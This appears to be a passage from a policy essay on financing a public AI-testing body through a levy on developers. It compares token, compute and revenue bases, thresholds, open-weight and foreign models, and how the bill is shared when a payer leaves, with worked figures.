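A levy on tokens would depend on a unit that developers define for themselves. If a developer redesigned its tokens to hold twice as much text each, it would halve its bill without selling any less. Some models also write long hidden reasoning before they answer. Papernotes' *Token Taxes*, a summary of a research paper, warns that developers could profit by not reporting these tokens, and describes audits that start with cheap outside checks and end with direct access to the model.

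Casar would measure both tokens and AI revenue so that companies can't avoid the tax by redefining a token, as he explained in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*. For a testing levy, using revenue alone would prevent this more simply, because redefining a token doesn't change what customers pay.

### Why a charge fixed in compute or tokens goes out of date

The price of using AI is falling so quickly that any fixed charge per unit of use would soon be out of proportion to it. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, cites critics of token taxes who say that token prices have fallen about 200-fold a year for two years running.

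A levy of one cent per million tokens is 0.1% of the price when a million tokens cost $10. Even if the price of the same quality of answer fell only tenfold a year, the levy would be 1% of the price after one year, 10% after two and 100% after three. Critics add that indexing the levy to falling prices would make the revenue collapse instead.

Customers also move to newer models, whose prices fall much less because the models are more capable. A fixed charge per token would therefore take a larger share of the price of old, cheap models that testers have already examined than of the powerful new ones that need testing most. A levy set as a percentage of revenue would avoid this problem.

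A fixed computing-power threshold has a similar weakness. The FRONTIER Act, New York's law and ARI's plan all use 10^26 operations to identify frontier developers. ARI warns that, as training methods improve, models trained with less computing power may match today's strongest ones. If the computing power needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take fewer than 10^25 in a little over two years, and a developer could build it without reaching the threshold.

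Under a charge on training compute, the same improvement would reduce a developer's payment without reducing the cost of testing. If the charge on a training run of 10^26 operations were $1 million, the charge on a model with the same abilities would be about $111,000 two years later. Larger training runs might make up the difference, but the testing body's budget would depend on developers choosing to do them.

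Developers and critics broadly agree that a threshold based on computing power can become outdated. Anthropic, which would set the line at 10^25 operations, accepts that the computing power needed for dangerous models may fall. Google would use 10^26 only until the regulator could replace it with a test of what a model can do, such as whether it helps with cyberattacks. A definition based on abilities would stay current for longer, but the testing body would have to test a model before it knew who should pay for the test. It would be simpler to use spending or revenue to decide who pays the levy, and abilities to decide which models get the most testing.

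### Models and companies that a revenue levy would miss

Developers use some models internally for months before selling them, and never sell others. ARI points to evidence that these models can reach dangerous levels of ability before any release. Under a levy on revenue, a developer that sells other models would still pay, but its payment would not rise to cover the cost of testing its internal models. Only a company with no sales would pay nothing, and a minimum yearly fee for any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion on AI development would fix that. The testing body would also need a separate legal right to examine internal models, whatever the levy is based on.

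An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, creates a larger gap. Its developer may earn nothing from most of its use, yet the public has more reason to want it tested because nobody can recall it. Congress could charge the cloud companies that run such models for customers, but those companies didn't train the models and can't explain how they work. Taxpayers are the most sensible source of money for this testing, which can be done without anyone's permission.

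Foreign developers that sell to Americans are easier to include. The United States could charge them on their American sales. Britain's online safety fees partly work this way, since they exempt companies with little British revenue. According to the Papernotes summary, a country can collect a charge on tokens used within its borders, but it can collect a charge on training compute only if the data centre is there.

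A levy of 0.05% would give American companies little reason to switch to foreign suppliers, since a company that spent $1 million a year on AI would save $500 by switching. Critics of token taxes warn of such switching, and a large tax might cause it. The small rate also weakens the case for exempting sales to other businesses. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood recommend that exemption for token taxes in Brookings' *The future of tax policy*, because a tax on each stage of production accumulates in the final price. At 0.05% the accumulation would be trivial, and an exemption could remove a large part of the base.

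The hardest problem is measuring AI revenue inside larger companies. A search company that adds AI answers to its results sells more advertising, but its invoices don't show how much of the extra money came from AI. If such a company has $400 billion of total revenue and attributes $10 billion to AI, a 0.05% levy would cost it $200 million if charged on total revenue and $5 million if charged on AI revenue. Anthropic's proposed legal definition counts only "AI-derived revenue", which is fairer to conglomerates but lets them decide how much of their revenue comes from AI. Jayapal's plan would largely remove the problem by forbidding AI companies to own search engines, social media companies or AI infrastructure, but making a $100 million levy easier to calculate is not reason enough to break up Google.

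A cheaper solution is to split the bill using two measures. Suppose two developers each spend $40 billion a year on AI development, including rented computing power. Developer A sells $30 billion of subscriptions, while developer B puts its models into a free search engine and reports $5 billion of AI revenue. The table shows how they would share a $100 million bill.

| | Split by AI revenue | Split by development spending | Half by each |
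|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | $85.7 million | $50 million | $67.9 million |
| Developer B | $14.3 million | $50 million | $32.1 million |

The mixed rule gives B less reason to hide its AI revenue, because half of the bill no longer depends on it. But it adds a second definition for lawyers to dispute, and spending is easier to disguise than sales, since the same engineers and chips may work on both frontier models and ordinary products.

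The levy also needs a rule for sales through intermediaries. When a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a developer's model and the cloud company keeps $30, the levy could count either $100 or $70 as the developer's revenue, but should not count both. Which amount it counts matters less than applying the same rule to every developer, since a developer that sells mostly through cloud companies would otherwise pay more or less than one that sells directly.

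### When one of five payers leaves

When a company that pays a share *s* of a fixed budget leaves, the others' bills rise by *s* ÷ (1 − *s*). The increase is 25% if the company was one of five equal payers, 50% if it paid a third of the budget, and 100% if it paid half. The universal service fund has more than 3,000 payers, so losing a typical one barely raises the others' bills.

When a developer stops paying the levy, the effect on the others depends as much on why it left as on its size. Suppose five developers, each with $40 billion in revenue, split a $100 million budget in proportion to revenue. Each pays $20 million, or 0.05% of revenue. If one goes out of business and its customers move to the other four, each of those has $50 billion in revenue and pays $25 million, which is still 0.05% and easily affordable. If one instead wins an exemption in court and keeps its customers, the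 others still have $40 billion each, and their rate rises to 0.0625%. They would be covering an exempt competitor's share, which gives them a reason to sue as well. A merger has no effect when the budget is split by revenue, but if it were split equally, a merger would leave four payers instead of five.

With a fixed rate like the gambling levy's, the remaining companies would pay the same rate, but in the exemption case the testing body would lose a fifth of its income. Much of its cost is staff, so it would probably have to stop hiring or lay people off. Any payer large enough to cause that has some power over the testers, even if it never mentions leaving. The law could reduce this power by requiring developers to pay first and dispute the bill later, as the FCC does.

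A reserve would give the testing body time to adjust. A $50 million reserve could cover the loss of a $20 million payer for two and a half years without raising anyone's bill. Building it over five years would add $10 million a year, or 10%, to developers' charges. The money would go unused in most years, and a legislature looking for savings might take it. Developers could also argue that a charge limited to the cost of testing can't be used to build a reserve, so the law should state how large the reserve may be and require the testing body to return any excess.

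A minimum grant from taxpayers would be another way to reduce the damage. If taxpayers always paid a third of the $100 million, each of five equal developers would pay $13.3 million, and losing one would put 13.3% of the budget at risk instead of 20%. The grant could also pay for tests of open-weight and foreign models. But Congress would vote on it each year and could cut it as soon as the levy was secure. The FDA can collect its fees only if public spending stays above a minimum. A rule like this discourages cuts, but if Congress made them anyway, the testing body could lose both sources of income.

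The definition of who pays will also need regular changes. Anthropic suggests that an agency review it at least once a year, and ARI proposes that the regulator review the computing threshold on a fixed cycle. More frequent reviews keep the base current but give developers more chances to lobby over the definition and more decisions to challenge in court. An agency with complete freedom to choose its payers would be vulnerable to a nondelegation challenge.

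Congress could avoid some of these disputes with a relative threshold, which would cover any company that spends at least a tenth as much on AI development as the biggest spender. The threshold would move with the industry without a new rule. But one company could push smaller developers out of the levy by spending far more than everyone else, so the law would still need a fixed amount above which every developer pays. Congress could index that amount to inflation and let the agency raise or lower it within limits set in the law. The agency could then bring the developer of a cheaper but dangerous model back into the levy without waiting for Congress, which the FRONTIER Act's one-way thresholds would not allow.
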